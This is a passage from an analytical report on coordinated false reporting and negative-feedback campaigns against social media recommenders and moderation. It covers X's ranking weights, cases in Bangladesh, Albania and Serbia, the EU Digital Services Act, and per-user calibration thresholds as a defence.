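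The entry does not identify a victim or include a figure for lost reach. It appeared on 3 April, so its evidence for that month covers at most three days. GCVE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a fuller copy of the record, includes a 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", which contradicts the description. Its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 comes from a standard formula based on how an attack works and does not measure harm. The record is therefore good evidence that the code allowed such an attack, but it does little to show that anyone succeeded with one.

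The company did not deny the effect in its reply. Its defense is partly reasonable, because a platform has good reason to show less of an account that thousands of people have sincerely blocked. But the company defended only the use of negative feedback in ranking, whereas Lois objected to a penalty that followed an account everywhere and that its owner could not appeal. Vumetric's *Welcome to open source, Elon. Your Twitter code just got a CVE* (2023) reports one user's suggestion that Twitter count blocks, mutes and reports only from accounts with a blue check. Elon Musk, who owned the company, responded by asking who was behind the "botnets" (networks of automated accounts) and, according to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* (2023), offered a million-dollar bounty if they were convicted.

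### How the old system used negative feedback

Some of the old system's penalties affected only the feed of the person who gave the feedback. When a viewer tapped "Not interested" on a post, the system cut the scores of that author's posts to a fifth in that viewer's feed, and the penalty faded over 140 days. According to ernests in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the system did not add these penalties up across users, so through this rule alone, a thousand false taps would have changed only the attackers' own feeds.

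The ranker also predicted the probability of each reaction a viewer might have to a post, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* gives a weight of −74 for a block, a mute or a request to see less, and −369 for a report. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by teaching the algorithm what they didn't want.

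Lois was concerned about the reputation score, which applied to every viewer. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, pashanomics doubted that bots could lower it much. Twitter used PageRank, which gives an account more influence if influential accounts are connected to it. Bots rank low, so their blocks should count for little if Twitter had implemented PageRank correctly, which pashanomics could not confirm. The argument is weaker for a campaign by real users with many followers. The system kept only the last 90 days of unfollows, so an account could recover from one wave of them, though perhaps not from repeated waves.

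### A prediction for each viewer

X published a new ranking system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May and August. According to the project's documentation, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A penalty that engineers built from block counts would be such a feature, so the 2023 attack probably no longer works as Lois described it.

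The new ranker, a model called Phoenix, predicts how likely each viewer is to like a post, reply to it, and so on. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counted 18 such probabilities in one version of the code, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August version, puts the number at about sixty. The predictions include the chances that the viewer will tap "Not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. As before, the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. A separate filter removes posts by authors whom the viewer has already blocked or muted.

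The August release included the weights, which Social Media Today listed in rounded form. X keeps adjusting them. The newest figures come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which analyzes the early December 2026 release.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Not interested | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −74 | −59 | −58.8 |
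| Block | −74 | −31 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Between August and December, the weight on "Not interested" grew by 29% and the weight on a like grew by 42%, so "Not interested" now counts about 79 times as much as a like, down from 86.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in X's ranking formula apply to predicted probabilities, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has received. Many people misread the weights, dividing 234 for a report by 0.5 for a like and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. The report weight is large because reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to have any influence on the score.

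Here is an example with the December weights and invented probabilities for one viewer and one post. It leaves out the other predictions.

| Reaction | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.708 | 0.071 |
| Copy the link | 0.5% | 20 | 0.100 |
| Follow the author | 1% | 4 | 0.040 |
| Not interested | 0.1% | −55.72 | −0.056 |
| Mute | 0.02% | −58.8 | −0.012 |
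| Block | 0.02% | −31.2 | −0.006 |
| Report | 0.01% | −234 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.114 |

If the predicted chance of a report rises only slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, the total falls just below zero. The August code compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so such a post ranks below every post with a positive total. A feed shows about 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, so the viewer would almost certainly never see it.

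### How false reports could still reach strangers

Social Media Today concluded that the penalties apply only to the individual viewer and do not reduce an account's wider reach. This is true of a single score, because the formula uses only the predictions for one viewer. But the model learns to make those predictions from many people's behaviour, so false reports in its training data could change its predictions for other viewers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* leaves this possibility open, and adds that coordinated reports could also affect moderation, which is the usual target of campaigns to get accounts removed.

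The damage would depend heavily on the target's size. Suppose honest viewers report 1 in 10,000 of the posts they see from an account, and 40 colluders each see and report one post.

| Honest views in the training data | Honest reports | False reports | Apparent reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 40 | 0.41% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 40 | 0.0104% |

If the model predicted the apparent rate for every viewer, the example post's score would fall to about −0.82 for the small account and barely change for the large one.

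But Phoenix uses each viewer's recent actions and a learned profile of the viewer, so the false reports might change its predictions mainly for people who behave like the colluders. Colluders might get around this by first following and liking the same accounts as the target's real audience, but that would take much more work than blocking the target from a thousand new accounts.

False reports could also have a lasting effect. Once a post has a negative total for most strangers, few of them see it, so the model gets few honest reactions that might correct its prediction. X partly remedies this by sometimes showing a new post from a smaller account at around the sixteenth place in strangers' feeds. Mick puts the limit on account size at 50,000 followers. Likes from honest viewers would then be evidence against the false reports.

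### Bots that reply and then block

In May 2025, between the releases of X's old and new ranking code, the journalist Overton described what looked like an attack through blocks in *I Was Targeted by a Hostile Crypto Spambot Swarm* (Overton, 2025). Overton wrote that dozens of accounts replied to Overton's posts with praise for a supposed crypto trader and then immediately blocked Overton, and that likes and reposts declined. Phil Magness, an economic historian who had the same experience, believed the blocks were meant to make the algorithm treat a person's posts as widely unwanted.

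Overton admitted it was hard to know whether this was true, and got no answer from X. The experts Overton consulted disagreed. Emma Briant, who studies propaganda, thought the goal was to suppress a journalist's posts and that blocks lower an account's reputation score. James Bachini, a blockchain specialist, thought it was a network-wide spam problem rather than a politically motivated attack.

The only evidence is the order of events. Likes may have dropped after the wave of spam because of ordinary fluctuation, or because the spam put off real readers. The bots might also have blocked Overton simply to make it harder to respond to them. Briant's explanation fits the 2023 code, but that code was two years old by then, and X had not confirmed that it still used the reputation score.

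In 2022, bots flooded Twitter with Chinese-language spam that buried posts about a protest, and researchers suspected the Chinese government of deliberately suppressing them. According to DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024), the bots were more likely trying to sell their services and hid the posts by coincidence.

Similar claims have continued under the new system. In *Does the new X Algorithm Discourage Debate in the Public Square?*, imkingginger blamed unfollows, mutes and blocks for a sudden loss of reach in June 2026, the week after a personal record of 5 million impressions. Reach tends to fall after a record week. Posts that reach more strangers also attract more blocks, so a rise in blocks could precede a fall in reach without causing it.

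A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could create matched pairs of accounts that post the same material, have a group block one account in each pair, and compare the two accounts' reach among users outside the group. The experiment would have to run until X had trained its model on the blocks, or it might miss the effect.

### What the code leaves out

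Both releases omit parts that would determine whether an attack works. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out that the 2023 release lacked key parameters and model weights, and igorbrigadir's *awesome-twitter-algo* lists the trust and safety components among the missing parts. Readers could see the penalty for blocks but not whether another system first discarded blocks from bots.

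X released far more in August 2026. According to Slashdot, Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product, said people could even run the ranker outside the company. However, *What's missing*, a list of gaps in that release, includes the trained weights of the live Phoenix model, the way X builds each user's action history, and the real values of several cut-offs, which X had replaced with 9.99. Mick found that one switch in the December ranking code was not public, so a feature that appears in the code may not be active.

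Outsiders can therefore calculate how a given rise in the predicted chance of a report would affect a post, as in the example above, but not how many false reports would cause that rise. A few dozen might be enough against a small account, unless X removes suspicious accounts' reports before training, in which case the number could be very large.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that the August release also came with a tool that lets users check their posts for restrictions. The tool could help someone in Overton's position rule out a formal restriction. But a post with no restriction can still rank low because the model predicts that people will dislike it. Its author would need to know what data the model was trained on, and which users it came from, to tell whether false reports were the reason.

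## Mass reporting campaigns and the rules against them

Most of the evidence that groups organise false reports comes from removals, because people who lose an account know at once, and journalists can record who lost what and when. People who lose reach, like the X users who blamed mass blocking, can rarely find out why. The evidence from removals shows that such groups exist and have a motive, but not that they changed anyone's recommendations, because the groups filed violation reports, often copyright complaints, to get content taken down.

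### Bangladesh

The clearest evidence comes from Bangladesh, where some groups announced what they were doing. In 2024, a student-led uprising forced out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of the Awami League. In January 2025, supporters of the uprising began losing their Facebook accounts. According to The Daily Star's *Pro-uprising activists, journalists targeted in Facebook hacking spree*, the victims included student leaders and coordinators of the Students Against Discrimination movement.

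Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, a government adviser on technology, blamed the loss of the accounts on groups that had falsely reported them for breaking Facebook's rules. Taiyeb said that one group, Crack Platoon-Bangladesh Cyberforce, had claimed responsibility for disabling an account and that its page linked to Awami League accounts. Those links are weak evidence that the party was involved, and Taiyeb worked for the government that had replaced the Awami League's. Hackers were also breaking into accounts at the time, so it is unclear how many accounts were lost because of false reports.

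In December 2025, Meta removed the Facebook page of Asif Mahmud, a prominent figure in the uprising who was preparing to run for parliament. The page had more than three million followers. In The Financial Express' *Meta takes down Asif Mahmud's official Facebook page*, Mahmud blames people who shared links in Telegram groups to organise mass reporting of three videos about a murdered activist. The article mentions a screenshot of the removal but no copies of the Telegram messages.

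The evidence is much stronger for attacks on two volunteer archives of the uprising, which Global Voices investigated in *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026). In February 2026, Meta suspended the main page of the July Revolutionary Alliance, which had about 547,000 followers. The other archive, The Red July, lost pages with about 300,000 and 125,000 followers after they received eight to ten copyright strikes at once. Some of the archived footage is evidence in trials over the violence of 2024.

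Several facts point to an organised effort. One account privately warned the Alliance to delete certain posts or lose the page, and within two days about seven posts had drawn copyright claims. The Alliance contacted people whose names were on the complaints, and they said they had not filed any. A page called Network-71 announced that it would remove The Red July's content, and members of such groups later posted screenshots celebrating removals. One group that boasted of using copyright complaints called itself Crack Platoon, a name much like that of the group from January 2025.

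Even so, Global Voices could not establish how many people took part. A few people with enough email addresses could have sent all the complaints. The Alliance also doesn't claim to own everything it posted, so some posts may have infringed copyright, though apparently not the complainants' own.

Bangladeshi critics had faced mass reporting before. For the undated article *How critical voices are taken down on social media*, Chowdhury surveyed 17 activists, bloggers and journalists. After one woman wrote about a six-year-old girl wearing a veil, religious radicals opened a fake account in the woman's name and mass-reported her real one, which she never got back.

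### Albania

Protests began in Albania at the end of May 2026 over a €1.4 billion resort planned for a protected stretch of coast, and grew into a wider movement against the government called the "Flamingo Revolution". Many people followed it on Instagram because they did not trust television to cover it. Alesia Burnazi, a communications expert, posted video reports from the protests in Tirana. At the end of August, Instagram deleted ten of her videos on copyright grounds, and on 3 September it disabled her account without explanation, according to *BIRN* (2026), a network of investigative reporters in the Balkans.

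Dozens of other accounts linked to the protests went down within about 24 hours, including the verified account of an opposition MP, Agron Shehaj. CEETV's *Wave of Instagram account closures and restrictions in Albania* (2026) notes that protesters and politicians put the number at around 100 or at more than 200, but that neither figure is confirmed. Two days later, the broadcaster Euronews Albania lost its Instagram account. SafeJournalists' *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* adds that the news site Citizens.al, which had been documenting the suspensions, also lost its Facebook page.

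The evidence for coordination is mainly copyright complaints. Users said they had received complaints about footage they filmed themselves, and Instagram restored some of it on appeal. *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution*, a press release from Repro Uncensored, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes accounts that received several copyright notices within minutes and new profiles that received complaints soon after the old ones disappeared.

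Repro Uncensored also says that one person admitted to being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. CEETV is more cautious, saying that an alleged complainant reportedly told an activist this. If the story is true, there is a market for false reports, and a client doesn't need any followers to use it. But a stranger who contacts a victim may be boasting or hoping for money, and the admission does not identify who paid.

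Activists and opposition politicians accused the government. Prime Minister Edi Rama replied that opponents had played blame games for as long as he had been in politics, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Akuzohet se u mbylli llogaritë e Instagram-it mbështetësve të protestës, reagon Rama*. Meta acknowledged that it had removed some accounts by mistake, and restored them. According to the European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation*, no verified evidence identifies the people responsible or shows that all the accounts were removed by the same method or in a single operation. Meta's admission does not show whether a campaign or Meta's own software caused the mistake, since Meta would have had to restore the accounts in either case.

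### Serbia

Attacks in Serbia show how hard it is to tell false reports from other kinds of manipulation. The Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia recorded at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media between 8 and 30 January 2026. ARTICLE 19's *Serbia*, a joint statement by press freedom groups, says that Meta suspended the accounts of the photojournalists Irena Radosavljević and Gavrilo Andrić after dozens of fake profiles falsely reported them. In other cases, with no known reports, attackers sent thousands of fake followers to an account, and Meta then suspended it for unusual activity.

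The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, collected testimonies from 20 users who had lost their accounts. The group's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026) reports that almost none had received a clear explanation, although Meta promptly restored most of the accounts once a human reviewed them. Surges of followers did not always coincide with suspensions. Meta suspended the election-monitoring group CRTA without any surge, while the news outlet Zoomer had one and kept its account.

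Either false reports or an error by Meta could explain CRTA's suspension. An earlier article, SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage*, leaves open whether the fake profiles were mass-reporting their targets or Meta's software was reacting to the strange activity. The evidence that someone organised the followers is stronger. The accounts of the television channel N1 and the magazine Radar each gained around 23,000 followers in one hour, and some of the same profiles followed both Radar and Zoomer.

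Meta had earlier removed more than 5,000 Facebook accounts in a network linked to Serbia's ruling party, according to the same article. This shows that the party's supporters had run fake accounts on a large scale. But Meta removed the network for misleading people about who was behind it, not for false reporting, and nothing links it to the attacks of 2026.

### Networks that Meta removed for mass reporting

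Outsiders have to infer coordination from timing, threats and boasts, but Meta can check which accounts reported whom, and it has occasionally published its findings. In December 2021, it said it had removed a network in Vietnam that coordinated false reports against activists and other critics of the government. In April 2022, it said it had removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for offences such as hate speech and bullying. The network's members had organised partly in a Facebook group supposedly about cooking. Some targets in these campaigns received hundreds or thousands of complaints.

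These are the only cases here in which someone with access to the reports confirmed that a group had coordinated them. Both are more than four years old, and outsiders have only Meta's account of them. Meta described what the networks were trying to do but not how many posts or accounts they got taken down. The Russian group's 200 accounts are enough to attack a few individuals, but they are a negligible share of Facebook's users, so a group of that size could not noticeably move a threshold that a platform calibrates on all its users.

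### What creators say

News coverage of mass reporting focuses mostly on politics, but *The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) found that people who make a living from social media face it too. Meisner conducted in-depth interviews with creators who had experienced mass reporting, and describes it as a form of harassment that turns a platform's tools for protecting users against them. The creators had few sources of help afterwards, and the attacks also restricted their access to the platform's support. Because every participant had been targeted, the interviews can show how mass reporting affects people but not how common it is. The creators also could not see who had reported them, so their accounts are better evidence of the harm than of its cause.

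In *The Report Button is Just for Decoration*, Zhong, Nair and colleagues (2026) heard the opposite complaint from 19 YouTube creators they interviewed about dealing with hate and harassment. The creators reported abusive content but did not find reporting useful, and relied instead on moderating their own comments and on help from other creators.

Honest reports achieve little, yet false ones can bring down an account with half a million followers. This contrast is probably due in part to selection, since false reports that fail don't make the news. The type of report also matters. The creators were mostly reporting abuse, which a moderator has to interpret, while many of the successful attacks in Albania and Bangladesh used copyright complaints.

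Copyright complaints are also riskier to dispute. Zhong and colleagues point out that a creator who disputes a takedown under US copyright law has to give the other side enough personal information to file a lawsuit. An activist with reason to fear the person behind a complaint might give up the video rather than disclose that information.

### Wrongful bans without a campaign

Platforms also ban people by mistake without any organised reporting campaign. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception, and a week later it rejected Hanson's appeal. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition that asks Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

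In the same month, Meta had said it would give AI more power over both bans and appeals. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The 13% is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the staff make. If staff wrongly banned 100,000 accounts a year, the new tools would still wrongly ban 87,000.

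With that many errors, some activists will lose their accounts by chance during any large protest, and they will naturally suspect their opponents. Chance is a poor explanation when dozens of accounts from one movement go down in a day, as happened in Albania, but a faulty automated rule could also cause this. For example, if the rule wrongly matched protest footage to someone else's copyrighted video, it could take down the accounts of everyone who had shared the clip.

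The Bangladeshi archives are stronger evidence of a deliberate campaign, because the threats came before the complaints and the complaints were filed under the names of people who denied sending them. Even there, software may have caused much of the damage by accepting claims that a careful person would have rejected. An attack often needs both a campaign and an error-prone moderation system to succeed.

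### Does the number of reports matter?

Instagram says in its help pages that the number of reports about a piece of content does not determine whether it is removed. YouTube similarly says that if its reviewers find no violation, further reports will not change the outcome. Neither statement includes figures on how often the company removes harmless posts after one report compared with many.

Some of the evidence fits what the companies say. A single report can be enough: Chowdhury's article describes a blogger whose account Facebook turned into a memorial after someone sent it supposedly official proof that the blogger had died. In Serbia, some accounts went down after a surge of followers, with no known reports against them. A platform that removed whatever drew the most reports would also have trouble keeping any famous person's account online.

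But the number of reports can matter even if moderators ignore it. Suppose a platform upholds 5% of false complaints and suspends an account after upholding three against it. A group sends false complaints about different posts from one account, and the platform judges each complaint separately.

| False complaints | Chance that the platform upholds at least three |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 46% |
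| 100 | 88% |

In this invented example, nobody counts the reports, but a group that sends enough of them will probably succeed. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the platform's software had a consistent weakness, all ten complaints might succeed, much as The Red July received eight to ten strikes at once. The companies' statements may therefore be accurate for a single post but misleading for an account.

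Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, upheld a ban on someone who had threatened a journalist with violence. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board also raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts generally.

### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has rules against some kinds of false reporting. It requires platforms to let anyone notify them of content that person considers illegal. Under Article 16, the sender should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and normally include their name and email address. They must also confirm that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate.

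Article 23 covers abuse of this system. If someone frequently submits notices that are "manifestly unfounded", the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The same applies to people who frequently file unfounded complaints about a platform's decisions. Before suspending anyone, the platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share protects people who report a lot and are usually right, as one prolific Instagram reporter in Etienne and Çelebi's study seems to have been.

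Article 23 works better against a single persistent offender than against a group. If 200 volunteers send one false notice each, none of them has sent false notices frequently. Someone who uses a new email address for every complaint, as the attackers in Bangladesh seem to have done, also looks like many people who each complained once. To apply the rule, the platform would first have to work out that the notices came from the same source.

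Another obstacle is that the rule covers only "manifestly" unfounded notices. According to the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see, without any substantive analysis, that it is unfounded. A claim that a gym selfie is terrorist propaganda would qualify, but a false claim to own a video of a protest often would not, because the platform can't tell from the video who filmed it.

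Article 23 also covers only those violation reports that allege illegal content. A false copyright complaint can count as an unfounded notice because copyright infringement is illegal. A false report that a post breaks the platform's own rules on nudity, for example, does not count, although the platform may choose to punish it in the same way.

None of this directly helped the people in the cases above, since Bangladesh, Albania and Serbia are outside the EU. ARTICLE 19 and its partners still asked Meta to follow Articles 16 and 17 of the Act in Serbia. Article 17 entitles users to a clear statement of the reasons for a suspension. They also pointed to the European Media Freedom Act, which requires large platforms to contact media organisations before restricting them. This requirement would have helped Radar or Euronews Albania more than most of the Albanian victims, who were activists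 and civic groups and would probably not qualify as media.

### Suspension counts and trusted flaggers

Article 24 requires platforms to publish how many suspensions they impose under Article 23, with separate counts for people who posted illegal content, people who sent unfounded notices and people who filed unfounded complaints. Only the last two counts concern false reporting, so a large total could consist almost entirely of suspensions for posting illegal content.

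Even the right count of suspensions for unfounded notices is a poor measure of how much abuse there is. A platform that suspends nobody may have honest users, or it may never look for patterns among the senders. A rise in suspensions could mean more false notices or better detection. To judge the rule, researchers would also need to know how many notices the platform found to be manifestly unfounded, how many people sent them, and how much content it had removed in response before it found the problem.

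The Act also requires platforms to handle notices from trusted flaggers first. A national regulator grants this status under Article 22 to organisations that have expertise in finding illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and work accurately and objectively. REspect!, the German organisation whose users appeared in the survey of people who file violation reports, is a trusted flagger. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices, and a regulator can withdraw the status if they do their job badly.

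Priority thus depends on who sent a notice rather than on how many people complain, so a group can't gain it by opening more accounts. The group could still try to persuade a trusted flagger to forward its complaints, but the flagger has a reputation to protect and can look at the content first. The platform still has to decide whether the content is illegal. This approach would be hard to apply to negative feedback, because no organisation has expertise in what somebody else wants to watch.

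### Whether the Act covers "Not Interested"

Article 23 applies to notices of illegal content and complaints about a platform's decisions, so it does not cover false taps on "Not Interested". A tap contains no allegation of illegality, no reasons and no statement of good faith. It would also be hard to call a tap manifestly unfounded, because only the user knows whether it is false. A colluder could tap the button on every tenth video for a year and the platform would have no duty to act under Article 23, though it would be free to ignore the taps or ban such behaviour in its own terms.

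People whose videos are filtered out would also have few rights. A platform must give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking its rules. The risk-controlling recommender filters out a video because it predicts that a particular viewer will dislike it, so the video's maker would probably not be entitled to an explanation.

Article 34 comes closer. It requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems and "intentional manipulation" of the service affect those risks. This wording is broad enough to include a group that sends false negative feedback, even if all its members use their own accounts. Article 35 then requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and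 adapting their recommenders. A platform that wanted to use the shared threshold could run the same kind of simulation as De Toni and colleagues and include the results in its assessment.

A platform's risk assessment under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act would not necessarily have to cover such a campaign. The Act covers risks to matters such as fundamental rights, elections and public health. A group that buried news about a protest would raise such a risk, but one that filled strangers' feeds with old videos might not. Platforms also carry out the assessments themselves, although independent auditors check whether they have met their obligations. Article 34 doesn't apply to platforms with fewer than 45 million users in the EU. On those platforms, a group needs far fewer accounts to make up 1% of the calibration set.

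## Defence: a separate threshold for each user

A group can change strangers' feeds because the platform calibrates one threshold on everybody's reports. De Toni and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a platform could calibrate on a single user's data instead, "provided sufficient interactions are available". They wanted to stop honest users who report a lot from making the filter too strict for everyone else. In 2026, De Toni and colleagues tested the same idea as a defence against colluders.

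If each user has their own threshold, a colluder's reports tighten only the colluder's filter. In the test, ordinary users' feeds improved greatly. But the rule needs hundreds of records from each user, and the obvious ways to help people with short histories let colluding groups affect other users' filters again.

### The rule for one user

The threshold for user u is

λ̂_u = inf { λ : (Q_u/(Q_u+1)) · R̂_u(λ) + 1/(Q_u+1) ≤ α }.

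The platform sets each user's threshold with the shared rule, but uses only that user's calibration records. Q_u is the number of records from user u, and R̂_u(λ) is their average risk. As printed in the study, the formula for R̂_u averages Q_u copies of the same list's risk. A more natural reading is that each record is one interaction, which counts as 1 if the user reported the video and the filter would still let it through, and as 0 otherwise. The platform then applies the usual test to the number of interactions that count as 1.

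The five invented users from the explanation of the shared rule each have four records, and the risk limit is 0.25. Under the personal rule, the filter must remove all of a user's reported items, because leaving even one would give (1 + 1)/5, or 0.4, which is above the limit. The table shows how many of each user's four items the filter removes before and after user E falsely reports two items that the risk model scored at 0.1.

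| User | Shared threshold, honest reports | Shared threshold, E reports falsely | Own threshold, honest reports | Own threshold, E reports falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With personal thresholds, C keeps every item because C reported none. B reported two items, so B gets a filter strict enough to remove both. E's false reports remove two items for E and none for the other users.

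### The test under attack

De Toni and colleagues compared the two designs on the Kuaishou records, with 1% of calibration users following the lowest-risk strategy, which was the most damaging. The colluders reported 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw, and each attack ran ten times. Compared with the shared threshold, personal thresholds raised ordinary users' nDCG by up to 0.3 and their Recall by up to 0.4, and reduced repeated videos by about 99%. On average, the system had to filter or replace only about 1.5 of the 20 videos in a list. Both designs kept risk within the limit, though the shared threshold tended to reduce risk by more than the guaranteed amount.

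The two figures on repetition don't obviously match. If the shared threshold filled a list with 20 repeats, a 99% reduction would leave 0.2 repeats, not 1.5. The figures could both be right if new videos took most of the filtered places, or if 99% was the largest reduction and 1.5 was an average over many settings.

### How much of the gain is protection

The attack by a 1% group lowered nDCG by at most 0.20, so undoing the attack could not by itself produce a gain of 0.3. Part of the difference may come from the platform's target. The 0.20 loss applies to a promised cut of 25%, whereas the defence was tested over a range of targets and gained more at higher ones. At high targets, the shared threshold lowers nDCG substantially even when all users report honestly.

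Personal thresholds also keep honest heavy reporters from affecting ordinary users, since these reporters raise a shared threshold even without an attack. De Toni and colleagues mention this benefit but never compare shared and personal thresholds without colluders, so it can't be separated from protection against the attack in their results. Here are some invented nDCG scores to show why the comparison matters.

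| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Personal thresholds | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Personal thresholds are better by 0.30 under attack, but they are also better by 0.10 without one, so only 0.20 of the gain is protection against the attack. The study reports only the equivalent of the right-hand column, the results under attack. Filling in the other column would take little work, since the code is public and the experiment would only need to run with no colluders.

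A separate threshold for each user helps even when there is no attack, and this may be the better reason to adopt the design. Most platforms cannot be sure that anyone is attacking them, but all have some users who report much more than others.

### How much history the rule needs

As with the shared rule, no threshold can pass unless 1/(Q_u + 1) is at most α, so each user needs at least 1/α − 1 records of their own. If one reported video survives, that user needs roughly twice as many.

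| Risk limit α | Records needed if no report survives | Records needed if one report survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 |
| 0.15% | 666 | 1,333 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 3,999 |

A limit of 0.15%, which cuts the average reporter's unwanted videos by about a quarter, requires 666 calibration records per user. That is feasible on a busy video app. The median user in the Kuaishou sample watched 4,623 videos in a month, and setting aside 15% of them for calibration, as the experiments did, would provide 693 records. On a film service where someone watches three films a week, collecting 666 records would take more than four years.

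A user with barely enough records also gets a fragile threshold. Between 666 and 1,332 records, the rule allows no surviving reports. If someone with 1,000 records accidentally taps "Not Interested" on a video scored 0.1, the threshold has to rise above 0.9, which removes every video with a score of 0.1 or higher. Under a shared threshold with thousands of calibration users, that one tap would hardly change the threshold. A platform with personal thresholds would need to make taps easy to undo.

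### Too few records in the experiment

A typical user in the experiment would have had only about 80 calibration records, so the lowest limit the rule could meet was 1/81, or 1.2%, about eight times the 0.15% in the example. If the experiment had applied the formula as written at limits as low as 0.15%, almost everyone would have received the strictest threshold and their lists would have filled with repeats, but the reported result was the opposite.

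The experiment therefore probably used a looser rule that the study does not describe. The simplest change would be to leave out the added 1. A user with no reports among the calibration records would then get no filter, and at a reporting rate of 0.2%, about 85% of users with 80 records would have no reports. This would explain why the system replaced so few videos, but not how the design met every target, as De Toni and colleagues say it did. By a rough calculation from the reporting rates on Kuaishou, people with at least one report in their calibration records would send less than 40% of all reports, so filtering only their feeds could not meet a target of 50%.

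Someone could settle this by reading the code. Until then, the test is weak evidence that a platform can have these gains and a valid guarantee at the same time. A colluder's reports affect only the colluder's own feed regardless of the test, because this follows from the design.

### Exchangeability within one person's history

The personal rule assumes exchangeability among one person's reactions rather than across users, so a user's next reaction has to resemble their past ones. Someone who taps "Not Interested" on everything about weddings for a month after a broken engagement violates this assumption.

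In *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings*, Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan (2023) point out that people differ from one another and that the same person's behaviour changes over time. They tried a version of conformal prediction that calibrates on data from the target user. This deals with differences between people but not with changes in one person's behaviour.

The Kuaishou test could not reveal the problem either, because its random split put each user's calibration and test records in the same weeks. A fairer test would calibrate on the first three weeks and test on the fourth. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that they assume stable preferences.

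A platform could calibrate only on recent records, but it would then have fewer records to use. At the median Kuaishou viewing rate, with 15% of viewings set aside, 666 records cover about a month, so the user's tastes would have to stay roughly the same for that long.

Even for someone whose tastes never change, the guarantee is an average over the histories that person might have had. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an "unlucky" calibration set can give poor results despite a valid guarantee. Suppose many users each have 666 records and dislike 0.2% of what they see. By chance, about 26% of them will have no reports in those records. The rule gives these users no filter, so their risk stays at 0.2%, above the 0.15% limit. Stricter filters for the others bring the average down. A shared threshold has the same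 weakness, but it depends on one large sample instead of millions of small ones.

### People who never report, and people who report a lot

On Kuaishou, 71% of sampled users reported nothing in a month. Once such a user has enough records, the rule chooses the lowest threshold and filters nothing. This is ideal for satisfied users, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of approval. Users who dislike videos without reporting them lose the protection they used to get from other people's reports.

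Honest users who report many videos, by contrast, get stricter filtering with personal thresholds. Under a shared limit of 0.15%, someone who objects to 2% of videos can stay above the limit as long as the average across users is below it. If the same limit applies to each user, the recommender has to cut that person's unwanted videos by more than 92%, and may fill the feed with repeats to do so. A platform could set a looser limit for heavy reporters, or let users choose their own, as the 2025 design already allows.

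### New users

A new user has too few records for any threshold to pass, so the fallback in Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule would give them the strictest filter on the platform, even if they had reported nothing. They also have hardly any safe videos to repeat, so their feed would be almost empty.

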